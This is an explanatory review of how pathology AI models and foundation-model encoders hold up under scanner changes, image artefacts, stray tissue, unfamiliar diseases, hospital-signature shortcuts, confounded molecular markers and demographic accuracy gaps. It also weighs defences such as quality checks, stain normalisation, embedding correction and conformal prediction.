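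Noise, compression and changes in brightness lowered the average AUROC to about 0.4 to 0.6, which is close to guessing. It was 0.6 to 0.75 for changes of stain and colour, and 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zooming. An ordinary laboratory will rarely produce the worst possible noise, so the lowest figures don't predict how often a model would fail in use. The prostate study's worse result for blur isn't directly comparable, because that study counted every tile whose classification changed, while the AUROC reflects only how well a model ranks the tiles.

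Robustness rose modestly with model size up to about 300 to 600 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts in training), then levelled off. Models with more than a billion parameters, such as GigaPath and H-Optimus-1, were no more robust and sometimes slightly less so. The most robust group included Virchow2 and UNI2, which have 600 to 700 million parameters, but also the much smaller EXAONEPath. The models were also trained on different slides, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of size, but its results give hospitals a good reason not to treat size as a sign of reliability.

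In a second test, Yajnik and colleagues grouped similar tiles together and tested each model on a group unlike those used to train its classifier. The average AUROC fell by 0.02 on a collection of bowel tissue and by 0.23 on PanNuke, which covers many organs. PanNuke's usual split puts tiles from the same patient in both the training and the test data, which inflates the original score and accounts for part of the drop.

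### The same slides on several scanners

Rescanning the same glass slides is more realistic than altering images digitally, and it still holds the disease constant. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners from three manufacturers. They trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and three routine markers, using 13 foundation models and one general image network as encoders.

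The AUROC stayed largely the same from scanner to scanner, but the predicted probabilities shifted. The same tumour could therefore fall above the decision threshold on one scanner and below it on another. No encoder reliably avoided this problem, and differences in size, age or amount of training data did not explain which ones did better. CONCH and its successor, which learned from images paired with text, seemed less sensitive to the scanner but were not among the most accurate.

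Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues at the Korean company Lunit found similar instability in lung cancer in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025). They scanned 323 specimens on six scanners and used five foundation models to predict EGFR mutations, which affect the choice of drugs. For each tumour they divided the standard deviation of the model's raw outputs by the size of their mean. This ratio averaged between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on the foundation model. But it becomes very large when the mean is near zero, as it is for borderline cases, so a few of those could account for much of the average.

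The Lunit team then trained a small extra network to give the same specimen similar embeddings on every scanner, while keeping the embeddings of different specimens apart. This cut the variation by 8% to 69%, and the AUROC rose slightly with all five foundation models. The training used only 54 specimens, but each had to be scanned on several machines.

### Tissue from another patient

Laboratories handle many patients' tissue with the same tools and water baths, so a fragment sometimes lands on the wrong slide. Pathologists call this a floater. Irmakci and colleagues cite studies that found stray tissue on up to 3% of slides, with an average area of 1 square millimetre. They estimate that a laboratory like theirs, which produces a million slides a year, can expect 30,000 contaminated slides, about 120 of them with a high risk of causing a misdiagnosis. Few seem to do harm, because pathologists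 learn early in training to recognise and ignore stray tissue.

Models have no such training. Irmakci and colleagues built one model for prostate biopsies and three for placentas, then added tiles of foreign tissue to the slides without altering the patient's own tiles. The prostate model was initially 92% accurate, but its false-positive rate reached 97% when they added a total of 0.033 square millimetres of bladder tissue, about one-thirtieth the area of an average floater.

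This was close to a worst case, because the researchers picked the bladder tiles that drew the most attention from the model, and the bladder sample was itself a low-grade tumour. It's understandable that a cancer detector would react to tumour cells, but the man whose slide it was would still get a false alert.

Benign tissue caused errors too. In the placenta model that detects diseased blood vessels, adding one tile of benign prostate for every 100 tiles of placenta lowered the average of sensitivity and specificity from 0.74 to 0.69. In the placenta model that classifies lesions, adding 20 tiles of blood per 100 raised the number of slides wrongly labelled as clots from 4 to about 27. All four models gave stray tiles at least as much attention weight as the average tile of the patient's own tissue. However, the encoders were trained on everyday photographs, so models built on pathology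 foundation models may be less affected.

### Diseases missing from the training data

Even a model that estimates its own uncertainty can be confidently wrong about a disease missing from its training data. *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) cites one such model, which distinguishes two types of lung cancer. When its developers tested it on slides of other cancers, it confidently assigned 21.5% of those slides to one of its two types.

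Dippel and colleagues took the opposite approach of learning the common findings closely and flagging everything else. In stomach and colon biopsies at the Charité hospital in Berlin, ten common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 rarer diseases made up the rest. The team trained models on the common findings and none of the rarer diseases. The best model learned to distinguish tiles of the common findings from tiles of other organs, such as kidney and liver, which stood in for unfamiliar findings. A slide's anomaly score was the average score of the top-scoring 10% of its tiles.

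The AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar diseases was 0.95 in the stomach and 0.91 in the colon. On slides from a Munich hospital that used a different scanner, it was 0.945 and 0.859, though the team had excluded Munich slides with a kind of tearing that did not occur in Berlin. Results were best for malignancies, but 23 of the 31 malignant colon slides showed ordinary bowel cancer, so the evidence for rarer colon malignancies comes from eight slides.

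The models did badly on subtle changes in the colon. They failed to recognise a harmless brown discolouration and intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection that appears only as a thin fuzzy line of bacteria on the surface. They also scored low on two types of colitis. Pathologists also find these changes difficult, and need special stains for the infection and both types of colitis. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025), which covers 23 general methods, describes a broader difficulty: normal tissue is repetitive, abnormal tissue varies widely, and pathologists have to zoom in and out to judge it.

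The evidence doesn't support the suggestion by Dippel and colleagues that software could already diagnose up to a third of the common biopsies without any risk of missing a rarer disease. With a threshold low enough to catch every abnormal slide, the model cleared 36% of the common stomach biopsies but only 4% of those from the colon. The team also set the threshold on the same slides it used to report the result, 100 abnormal ones for each organ. Even if the model caught all 100 abnormal slides in a fresh test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 4%.

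### Slide checks and colour correction

The simplest defence is to identify bad slides before the model scores them. The software toolbox *SliDL* sorts tiles into tissue, background and artefact, so developers can discard the last two. *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* simulates a day of biopsy checks with a newer tool. In *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*, researchers trained a network to judge whether scans of old prostate slides were usable, and compared its scores with those of three specialist pathologists.

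That network works at 5× magnification, where one pixel covers about two thousandths of a millimetre. The blur that made the prostate detector lose 5% of its tumour tiles was narrower than that. A check at this magnification could therefore pass a slide that is too blurred for the model, even if the check agrees with pathologists, who would accept the slide too. The results of such checks can also depend on the scanner. Thiringer and colleagues decided against a standard blur filter for their rescanned slides because the share of tiles it removed from some of them varied considerably between scanners. Rescanning a blurred slide is safer than discarding its blurred tiles, which may contain the tumour.

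Colour correction is a partial defence. One common method measures the stain colours on a slide and shifts them to match a reference slide. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues found that their model worked well after this step, but that the network's internal representations of tiles still clustered by scanner. Only a generative network, which redraws each tile in another style, removed the clustering, but redrawing could also change the tissue's appearance in ways that matter. There is less evidence for calibrating the scanner itself. The operator of one scanner had set brightness and contrast by eye, and raising them further hurt the model more on those scans than on any others. This supports using the manufacturer's settings, but the finding comes from only one scanner, and the team did not recalibrate it to see if the model recovered.

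Other methods correct the embeddings instead of the image. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, use other regions of the same slide to estimate how the scanner has shifted an embedding. Their method brought embeddings from different scanners 16% to 39% closer together, though closer embeddings do not guarantee the same diagnosis. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends matched scans of the same tissue for improving foundation models after their initial training. Labelled slides from the new site may help most. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024), adding even a small share of them to the training data quickly improved grading there.

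### Conformal prediction

A model can also abstain and leave a doubtful case to the pathologist. The difficulty is deciding how much doubt is too much, since a probability of 0.9 from a neural network does not mean that it is right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the limit from cases with known answers. Suppose a model distinguishes adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma of the lung:

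1. The laboratory chooses an error rate, alpha (α), which is the share of patients for whom it will tolerate an output that leaves out the true type. Here α is 0.2.
2. It runs the model on a calibration set, which is a group of patients with known diagnoses who played no part in training. Here there are nine.
3. For each patient it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true type. A high score means that the model did badly. The nine scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85.
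4. It finds the cut-off by multiplying (9 + 1) by (1 − 0.2), which gives 8. The eighth score is 0.60.
5. For a new patient, the output is a prediction set, which contains every type whose score is 0.60 or less. In other words, the model must give that type a probability of at least 0.40.

If the model gives a new patient 0.90 for adenocarcinoma and 0.10 for squamous cell carcinoma, the set contains only adenocarcinoma. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, the set contains both types, and the model has in effect abstained.

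The method works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. So 80% of the time, the score for the true type will be among the lowest eight, and the set will include that type. This holds no matter how poor the model is, but a poor model will abstain more often.

A set with both types always counts as correct, so the error rate among definite answers can exceed α even when the guarantee holds. If α is 0.05 and the model gives both types for 20 of 100 patients and is wrong about 5, then 5 of its 80 definite answers are wrong, or about 6%. The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, while a laboratory has only one. With 100 calibration patients and a target of 95%, the share of prediction sets that include the true type will usually be between 90% and 98%.

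### TRUECAM and the limits of its guarantee

Zhang, Wang and colleagues built conformal prediction into TRUECAM, a framework that developers can add to an existing model (*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, 2026). TRUECAM first rejects slides that are too different from the training data, discards tiles that don't help to distinguish the cancer types, and then produces a prediction set. The main test used the same two lung cancers as the example above.

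An older network, Inception-v3, misclassified 14 of 89 test patients on its own. With TRUECAM and an α of 0.05, it misclassified fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15, so roughly 5% of its definite answers were wrong. Asking a pathologist to settle 15 cases seems reasonable if it avoids ten errors. Foundation models made fewer errors on their own and needed fewer abstentions. Zhang and colleagues did not test how pathologists would respond to the abstentions.

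TRUECAM also met its targets on patients from a separate collection, but only after the team recalibrated it on 100 of them. The result supports local recalibration, but it gives little evidence of how the tool would perform if a hospital installed it with its original cut-off.

The guarantee fails when new slides differ from the calibration slides. Zhang and colleagues showed this by mixing in an equal number of slides of non-cancerous lung tissue, with the step that rejects unfamiliar slides switched off. The share of prediction sets that included the right answer fell to 47.7%, against a target of 95%, because "no cancer" was not one of the labels and every output for the non-cancerous slides was therefore wrong. With the rejection step on and set to catch 98% of the non-cancerous slides, the share rose to 93.1%, but TRUECAM also rejected 13.1% of the slides it should have accepted.

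A further adjustment, which makes the model abstain more often, brought the share close to 95%. The team calculated how much more often the model should abstain from calibration data that included unfamiliar slides, so the adjustment depends on future unfamiliar slides resembling those.

Normal lung tissue is fairly easy to recognise as out of place, but a change of scanner may be harder to detect because the slides still show the right disease. Suppose a squamous tumour gets a probability of 0.45 for the correct type on the old scanner. By the rule in the example, the set includes both types and the case goes to a pathologist. If a new scanner lowers that probability to 0.35, the set contains only adenocarcinoma, and the model gives a definite wrong answer where it used to abstain. Thiringer and colleagues measured shifts of this kind. A laboratory that relies on abstention would need to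 recalibrate with a new set of patients with known diagnoses whenever it changes its scanner or stain.

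## Tests of what models have learned: hospital signatures and confounded markers

A stress test can show that a new scanner changes a model's prediction, but not what the model was relying on. A model may be accurate on slides from a dozen hospitals and still work partly by recognising the hospital, or by detecting something that usually accompanies the marker it is meant to predict. To find such shortcuts, researchers examine what information the model's embeddings hold, or split the test results into groups within which the shortcut no longer helps.

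### Slides that reveal their hospital

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a network to identify which hospital had supplied a slide to TCGA, the public archive of tumour slides. Across six cancers, the AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. Hospitals also treat different patients, but a network given only clinical details, such as age and tumour stage, had an average AUROC of 0.623, so most of the clues came from the images.

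A network can pick up this signature without being trained to find it. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023), which covers 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions, reports that features from a network trained on everyday photographs identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design, trained to classify cancers in TCGA, did so with more than 86% accuracy.

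The hospital signature becomes a shortcut when what a model is meant to predict is more common at some hospitals than others. Only two of the larger contributors of breast cancer slides to TCGA sent slides mostly from patients whose disease progressed within three years. A network trained to predict progression could do well by learning to recognize those two institutions' slides.

Howard and colleagues measured how much the hospital signature matters by changing how they divided the data. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers split the patients into, say, three groups, train the model on two, test it on the third and then rotate. Each hospital usually has patients in all three groups, so the hospital signature helps the model in the test. Howard and colleagues instead put all of a hospital's patients in the same group, and used an optimisation method to keep the groups as similar as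 possible in other respects.

Of 56 features that the network could predict with hospitals mixed, 51 had a lower AUROC with hospitals kept apart, and the network could no longer detect 20 of them. The table shows some of the larger drops and one smaller one.

| Feature | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
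| RNF43 mutation, bowel cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Mucus-producing type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Separating the training and test hospitals had little effect on most predictions of features that pathologists can see on the slide. It made no difference for grade in head and neck cancer, for example, and little for grade in kidney cancer. The network could also still detect some mutations, including BRAF in bowel cancer. Several of the mutations it could no longer detect were rare, so chance may explain part of those drops in performance. Even so, testing on unfamiliar hospitals matters more for a model that predicts something no pathologist can see than for one that detects tumours.

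### The Robustness Index

Almost every encoder holds some information about the hospital, so it is more useful to ask whether that information outweighs information about the disease. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) proposed a way to measure this in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They compare a tile with the tiles whose embeddings are nearest to its own. If an encoder represents tissue well, the nearest tiles to a breast cancer tile should also show breast cancer, whichever hospital they came from. If the hospital has more influence on the embeddings, the nearest tiles will tend to come from the same hospital, whatever tissue they show.

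The Robustness Index takes each tile's nearest neighbours, 50 in this study, and adds up the counts over all tiles:

Robustness Index (original form) = neighbours of the same class / neighbours from the same hospital

Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 4 | 2 |
| Normal tissue | 3 | 1 |

Six neighbours show tumour and seven come from hospital A, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. A value above 1 would mean that the class outweighs the hospital.

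The four tumour tiles from hospital A count in both totals, although they can't show whether the disease or the hospital brought them close. If there were 40 of them instead of four, the index would be 42/43, or 0.98, with no more evidence that the encoder recognises tumour across hospitals. PathoROB, a later benchmark, leaves these tiles out:

Robustness Index (PathoROB form) = same class, other hospital / (same class, other hospital + other class, same hospital)

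In the example this is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. The scale now runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means the class outweighs the hospital. For the same set of neighbours, the two forms always give the same result on whether class or hospital is stronger, because both depend on whether the tumour tiles from other hospitals outnumber the normal tiles from hospital A. The scores are not comparable, though, as 0.86 is poor on the original scale and good on PathoROB's, so readers have to check which form a paper uses. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), for example, used the original form with 25 neighbours.

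De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 TCGA tiles from five cancers and five tissue suppliers. An encoder that arranged these tiles at random would have scored about 1, because a random neighbour was as likely to share a tile's cancer type as its supplier. Only Virchow2 scored higher, at 1.2. The other nine gave the supplier more weight relative to the cancer than chance would. UNI2-h and the first Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 came last at 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the supplier from the embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. Part of that difference may be unavoidable, because some tiles show too little to identify the organ.

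PathoROB is larger, with 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. Its developers, Kömen and colleagues, tested 20 foundation models and found scores from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025). Models with more training data tended to score higher, but none was fully robust. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, developers of new models have begun to report PathoROB scores alongside accuracy.

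The overall PathoROB score averages three datasets, so it can hide a very bad result on one of them. Phikon-v2 scores 0.469 overall, close to a tie between disease and hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's separate scores as 0.768 for oesophageal tissue, 0.619 for TCGA and 0.019 for Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch centres. On Camelyon, about 98% of the neighbours that count towards the score shared the hospital but not the diagnosis.

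The scanner probably accounts for a large part of the hospital effect that the index measures. Three of the Dutch centres used the same type of scanner, and their tiles formed a single cluster in Phikon-v2's embeddings. The other two centres each used a different scanner, and each centre's tiles formed a separate cluster.

### Robustness tile by tile

The index also leaves out many of the tiles. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that only 10% to 46% of Camelyon tiles contributed to the PathoROB score, depending on the encoder. At the setting they used, the index uses 11 neighbours, but the first neighbour that counts was typically about the 149th nearest. Two encoders can therefore be scored on different tiles.

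Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), scores each tile. It finds the five nearest tiles of the same class from other hospitals and the five nearest of another class from the same hospital, then compares the two groups' average distances from the tile. The score lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the tiles of the same class are closer.

On Camelyon, 13 of 20 pathology encoders had a positive median. Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest (0.20) and Hibou-L the lowest (−0.44). A standard accuracy test would not have separated CONCH from Hibou-L, because both distinguished tumour from normal tissue with about 97% accuracy. Grisi and colleagues also tested DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary images. It had a higher median (0.05) than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumour. Training on pathology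 slides evidently doesn't guarantee that an encoder will represent disease more strongly than hospital.

Even with the best encoders, the hospital signal was at least as strong as the disease signal in some tiles: 9% with GenBio-PathFM, 13% with Virchow2 and 23% with CONCH. The new measure, CRoMa, is useful mainly because it provides these figures. It ranks encoders much as the older scores do, and all of these scores closely follow how easily a classifier can recover the hospital from the embeddings.

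A single slide can also have its own signature. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on nine prostate biopsy slides from nine patients, all from Radboud in the Netherlands. The task was to label each tile as benign or as one of three Gleason patterns, the gland patterns pathologists use to determine the Grade Group. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when training and test tiles came from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% when the test slide was new. Judging by the benchmark's tile counts, a classifier that always answered "pattern 4" would have averaged about 46% on a new slide, so the weakest encoders did barely better than that.

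Nine slides is a very small sample, and tiles from the same tumour resemble each other for biological reasons too. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature of the seven but was also the most accurate on new slides. An encoder can therefore hold a lot of irrelevant information and still represent the disease well.

### Whether the signature causes wrong diagnoses

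A classifier built on such an encoder should learn to use the hospital signature only if the signature helps predict the training labels. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it does. They used four sets of slides, each from two centres. The tasks were to distinguish benign from malignant skin tumours, lymph nodes with and without cancer, two types of breast cancer, and two types of lung cancer.

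For each task, the researchers built training sets of equal size in which the diagnosis was increasingly associated with the centre. They measured this association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when diagnosis and centre are unrelated and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one centre. With equal numbers of slides from each centre and of each diagnosis, a V of 0.5 means that one centre supplied 75% of the malignant slides and 25% of the benign ones. The test slides always had a V of 0, so recognising the centre did not help a model classify them.

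Across encoders and datasets, accuracy fell as V rose. The centre signature in the tile embeddings therefore affects whole-slide results too, by an amount that depends on the encoder. Carretero and colleagues averaged balanced accuracy over the whole range of V. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing would give 50%. With an attention model to combine the tiles, CONCH scored 85%, Virchow2 72% and KAIKO 67%.

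A good Robustness Index did not guarantee a good result on the lymph nodes, where KEEP, one of the two best encoders on the index, averaged only 55%. That average reflects both general accuracy and resistance to the shortcut, so KEEP may simply have been poor at finding small metastases.

The experiment shows that harm can occur but doesn't measure how often. Carretero and colleagues created the correlation themselves, and few real training sets come close to a V of 1. But the effect also appears without such a set-up. De Jong and colleagues looked at breast and colon tiles that a nearest-neighbour classifier had misclassified. With Phikon-v2, the closest of the neighbours responsible for the error came from the same tissue supplier as the tile more than 95% of the time, compared with about one in five expected if the supplier played no part.

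Before using a model, a hospital should therefore ask how the diagnoses in the training data were spread across hospitals. If one hospital supplied most of the cancers and another most of the benign slides, high average accuracy on slides from those hospitals is weak evidence that the model can recognize cancer.

### Attempts to remove the signature

Stain normalisation, or colour correction, weakens the hospital signature but does not remove it. After normalisation, Howard and colleagues' network could still identify the hospital with an average AUROC above 0.85 for every cancer, even when they turned the images grey. In a separate simulation, they added the same artificial stain fault to 23 of 69 slides from one hospital. The network picked out the 23 perfectly before normalisation, and its AUROC was still at least 0.934 afterwards.

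Normalisation did make predictions more robust. With the best method, the share of features that the network could no longer predict when hospitals were kept apart fell from 36% to 17.5%. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend normalisation, but not as a substitute for testing on separate hospitals.

ComBat, a common method of batch correction, estimates how each hospital's embeddings differ from the rest in average and spread, and removes the difference. It is meant to preserve biological differences, but these are hard to separate from technical ones when hospitals have different mixes of patients. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for malignant tissue and 0 for benign, and that 80% of slides are malignant at hospital A and 20% at hospital B. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2. If a laboratory simply subtracts each hospital's average, a malignant slide from A gets 0.2 and a benign slide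 from B gets −0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the correction has removed real information about disease.

Carretero and colleagues found that ComBat lowered average accuracy in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, dataset and method, and raised it in 14. The mean change was a loss of 0.63 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a gain of 7.8 points to a loss of 8.5. Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with batch correction but, according to Ebbert and Della Corte, accuracy still dropped from one medical centre to another.

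Changing the encoder itself has given the largest measured gains. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv further trained, or fine-tuned, ten existing foundation models. The average PathoROB score rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved.

| Encoder | Camelyon score before | Camelyon score after |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
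| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 |

The fine-tuning data included none of the five Camelyon centres, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar hospitals. But after fine-tuning, Phikon's embeddings on Camelyon still reflected the hospital more than the disease.

Filiot and colleagues also report a 43% gain in performance on other tasks, but that figure is based on how the models rank against one another. The underlying scores changed much less. On a set of 63 slide-level tasks, for example, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. More usefully, the models became more robust without losing accuracy. It is still unclear whether this added robustness would allow a decision threshold set at one hospital to work at another.

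In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with strongly altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information afterwards. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026), a study of soft tissue tumours, reports that several foundation models were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training slides included a few with varied stains.

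Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, changed the original training data instead, limiting the number of tiles of each common tissue pattern so that rarer patterns had more influence on the encoder. HERO averaged 0.892 on PathoROB after training on about 575,000 slides, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2, which used 3.1 million. Li and colleagues work for Caris Life Sciences, which developed HERO, and their comparison can't separate the effect of tile selection from the effects of the network or its training. HERO was also still sensitive to staining. When a laboratory stained the same tissue by a different protocol, the matching tile was among HERO's ten nearest only 42% of the time.

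### Markers that occur together

Some shortcuts come from biology, so keeping hospitals apart does not remove them. Bowel cancers with microsatellite instability (MSI), the sign of faulty DNA repair, often carry a mutation in the BRAF gene as well. A model that recognises MSI can therefore seem to recognise BRAF mutations. These invented counts for 1,000 bowel cancers show how:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation | Total |
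|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No MSI | 50 | 800 | 850 |

Suppose a model detects MSI perfectly but detects no other sign of a BRAF mutation. If it labels every tumour with MSI "BRAF-mutated", it finds 60 of the 110 mutations (55%) and correctly labels 800 of the 890 tumours without one as unmutated (90%). Its AUROC for BRAF is 0.72, which many researchers would take as evidence of a real signal. Splitting the patients by MSI status reveals the shortcut, because the model gives the same answer for everyone within each group. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5 both among the 150 patients with MSI and among the 850 without it.

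Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer, as described in the peer review file of their paper, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. They first checked statistically which markers tend to occur together and which tend to exclude each other. They then trained models on TCGA slides to predict each marker, and measured the AUROC again within groups of patients who had the same related marker, the same tumour grade or a similar number of mutations. They also tested the models on CPTAC, a second public collection.

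Performance dropped within many of these groups. The AUROC for BRAF fell substantially among patients with the same MSI status, and the AUROC for MSI fell among patients with the same BRAF status. Tumours with MSI often respond to immunotherapy, whereas doctors treat those with the common BRAF mutation using drugs that block BRAF and related signals. A model that confuses the two markers could therefore lead doctors to choose the wrong drugs, even if its overall AUROC is high.

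Tumour grade was another confounder. Among endometrial cancers in TCGA, high-grade tumours are more likely than low-grade ones to have mutations in TP53, a gene often mutated in cancer, so a model can predict these mutations fairly well by recognising high grade. The table gives AUROCs for a simple classifier built on TITAN, a foundation model that represents whole slides.

| TP53 in endometrial cancer | All patients | High-grade tumours only |
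|---|---|---|
| TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The link between grade and TP53 is different in CPTAC, and the model performed close to chance among high-grade tumours there. Another model's AUROC among high-grade tumours was 0.70 in TCGA but 0.36 in CPTAC, which means it tended to rank patients in the wrong order. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to the changed link with grade. That can't fully explain the result, because a model relying on grade alone should score about 0.5 when every tumour is high-grade. Finer differences among the high-grade tumours, or a small number of patients, may have contributed.

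Breast cancer showed the same pattern. A TP53 model trained on all grades had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with about 0.73 for models trained and tested within a single grade. The single-grade models were trained on fewer slides, which would lower their accuracy in any case. But performance also fell when Dawood and colleagues kept the same model and split only the test patients by grade, so training set size can't explain the whole drop. Differences in patient demographics did not seem to explain the drop either.

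Dawood and colleagues first used two common designs, one based on attention and one that links neighbouring regions of the slide. When a reviewer asked if the problem lay in those particular models, they added TITAN and trained it both on one marker at a time and on all the markers together. The drops persisted, so a larger or newer model is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Developers need data from patients in whom the markers vary independently, and such patients are rare for some combinations.

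### What tumour grade alone can predict

Pathologists already grade tumours, so a model is useful only if it adds to what the grade shows. In *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026), the University of Warwick reports that AI models scored just over 80% for certain markers, against around 75% for tumour grade alone. The university calls these figures accuracy, but they are probably AUROCs, the measure used in the paper. Co-author Kim Branson, of the drug company GSK, compares predicting BRAF from MSI to "predicting rain by looking at umbrellas".

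Five points is a modest gain for a system that needs a slide scanner, software and local validation. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026), a review of 110 studies, nonetheless concludes that slides contain molecular information, and Howard and colleagues could still detect both MSI and BRAF mutations in bowel cancer with training and test hospitals kept separate. Such results show that a model has detected something related to the marker, but they can't show that it has detected the marker itself, because MSI and BRAF mutations occur together at every hospital.

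Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models should not replace molecular tests but could help with triage, with a laboratory test to confirm the result. They say the models could also be useful in research and when there is too little tissue for further tests. They set no minimum AUROC for triage because the right level depends on how common the marker is and how serious an error would be. They ask developers to report results by grade and related marker, and to compare every model with grade alone.

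As with MSIntuit, the danger in triage is that the model wrongly rules a patient out. Patients with unusual combinations of markers are especially at risk. In the invented example, a pre-screen for BRAF mutations that actually detected MSI would miss all 50 patients who had the mutation without MSI.

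## Comparisons of accuracy between patient groups

A model that performs well on average can still perform poorly for patients of one race, sex or age group, just as it can for a rare type of tumour. Researchers audit models for such gaps by measuring accuracy in each group separately. The main audits of pathology models have all found gaps, but they provide weaker evidence about the causes, and some of the gaps may be due to chance.

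### White and Black patients

In *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, Vaidya, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models for three tasks and compared the results by race. The third task involved IDH1, a gene whose mutations affect how brain tumours called gliomas respond to treatment. EBRAINS is a European collection of brain tumour slides.

| Task | Training slides | Test slides | AUROC gap, white and Black patients |
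|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal or lobular breast cancer | TCGA | Mass General Brigham, Boston | 3.0% |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma of the lung | TCGA | Mass General Brigham, Boston | 10.9% |
| IDH1 mutation in glioma | EBRAINS | TCGA | 16.0% |

The models were more accurate for white patients in all three tasks. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports that the tests covered more than 4,300 patients and gives a slightly higher figure for the breast cancer gap, 3.7%. Accuracy also differed by age and type of health insurance.

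The training data are an obvious possible cause of differences in accuracy between patient groups. More than 80% of TCGA patients have European ancestry, according to the review *Pathology Foundation Models*. In the TCGA lung cancer data that Zhang and colleagues used to test TRUECAM, 678 patients were white, 98 belonged to other racial groups and 165 had no recorded race.

Vaidya and colleagues tried two standard corrections. One gives extra weight in training to patients from under-represented groups. The other penalises the network when a second network can predict a patient's race from the first one's embeddings. Both helped only slightly, and the team couldn't try either on gliomas because EBRAINS does not record race.

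The team compared an encoder trained on everyday photographs with two trained on pathology slides, one of them the foundation model UNI. Foundation models narrowed the accuracy gaps between patient groups more than the weaker encoders did, even when the weaker encoders had the corrections. They did not eliminate the gaps.

The glioma result needs the most caution. The breast and lung tests used slides from a single health system, but the glioma test used TCGA slides from many hospitals, so differences between hospitals could explain part of the 16% gap.

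### Twenty cancer types and FAIR-Path

In December 2025, Lin, Yu and colleagues at Harvard Medical School published a wider audit of four pathology models across 20 types of cancer. They found gaps by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, as Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*. The models were worse at distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and types of breast cancer in younger patients. In some groups they were also worse at detecting breast, kidney, thyroid and stomach cancer. The OECD's *AI Pathology Models Exhibit Demographic Bias in Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) lists these findings as an AI incident.

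Chance would produce some gaps in an audit this large. If researchers test every task for gaps by race, gender and age at the usual 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, they will find at least one gap in about 14% of tasks (1 − 0.95³) even when the models are equally accurate for everyone. The reported share of tasks with gaps is twice that, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

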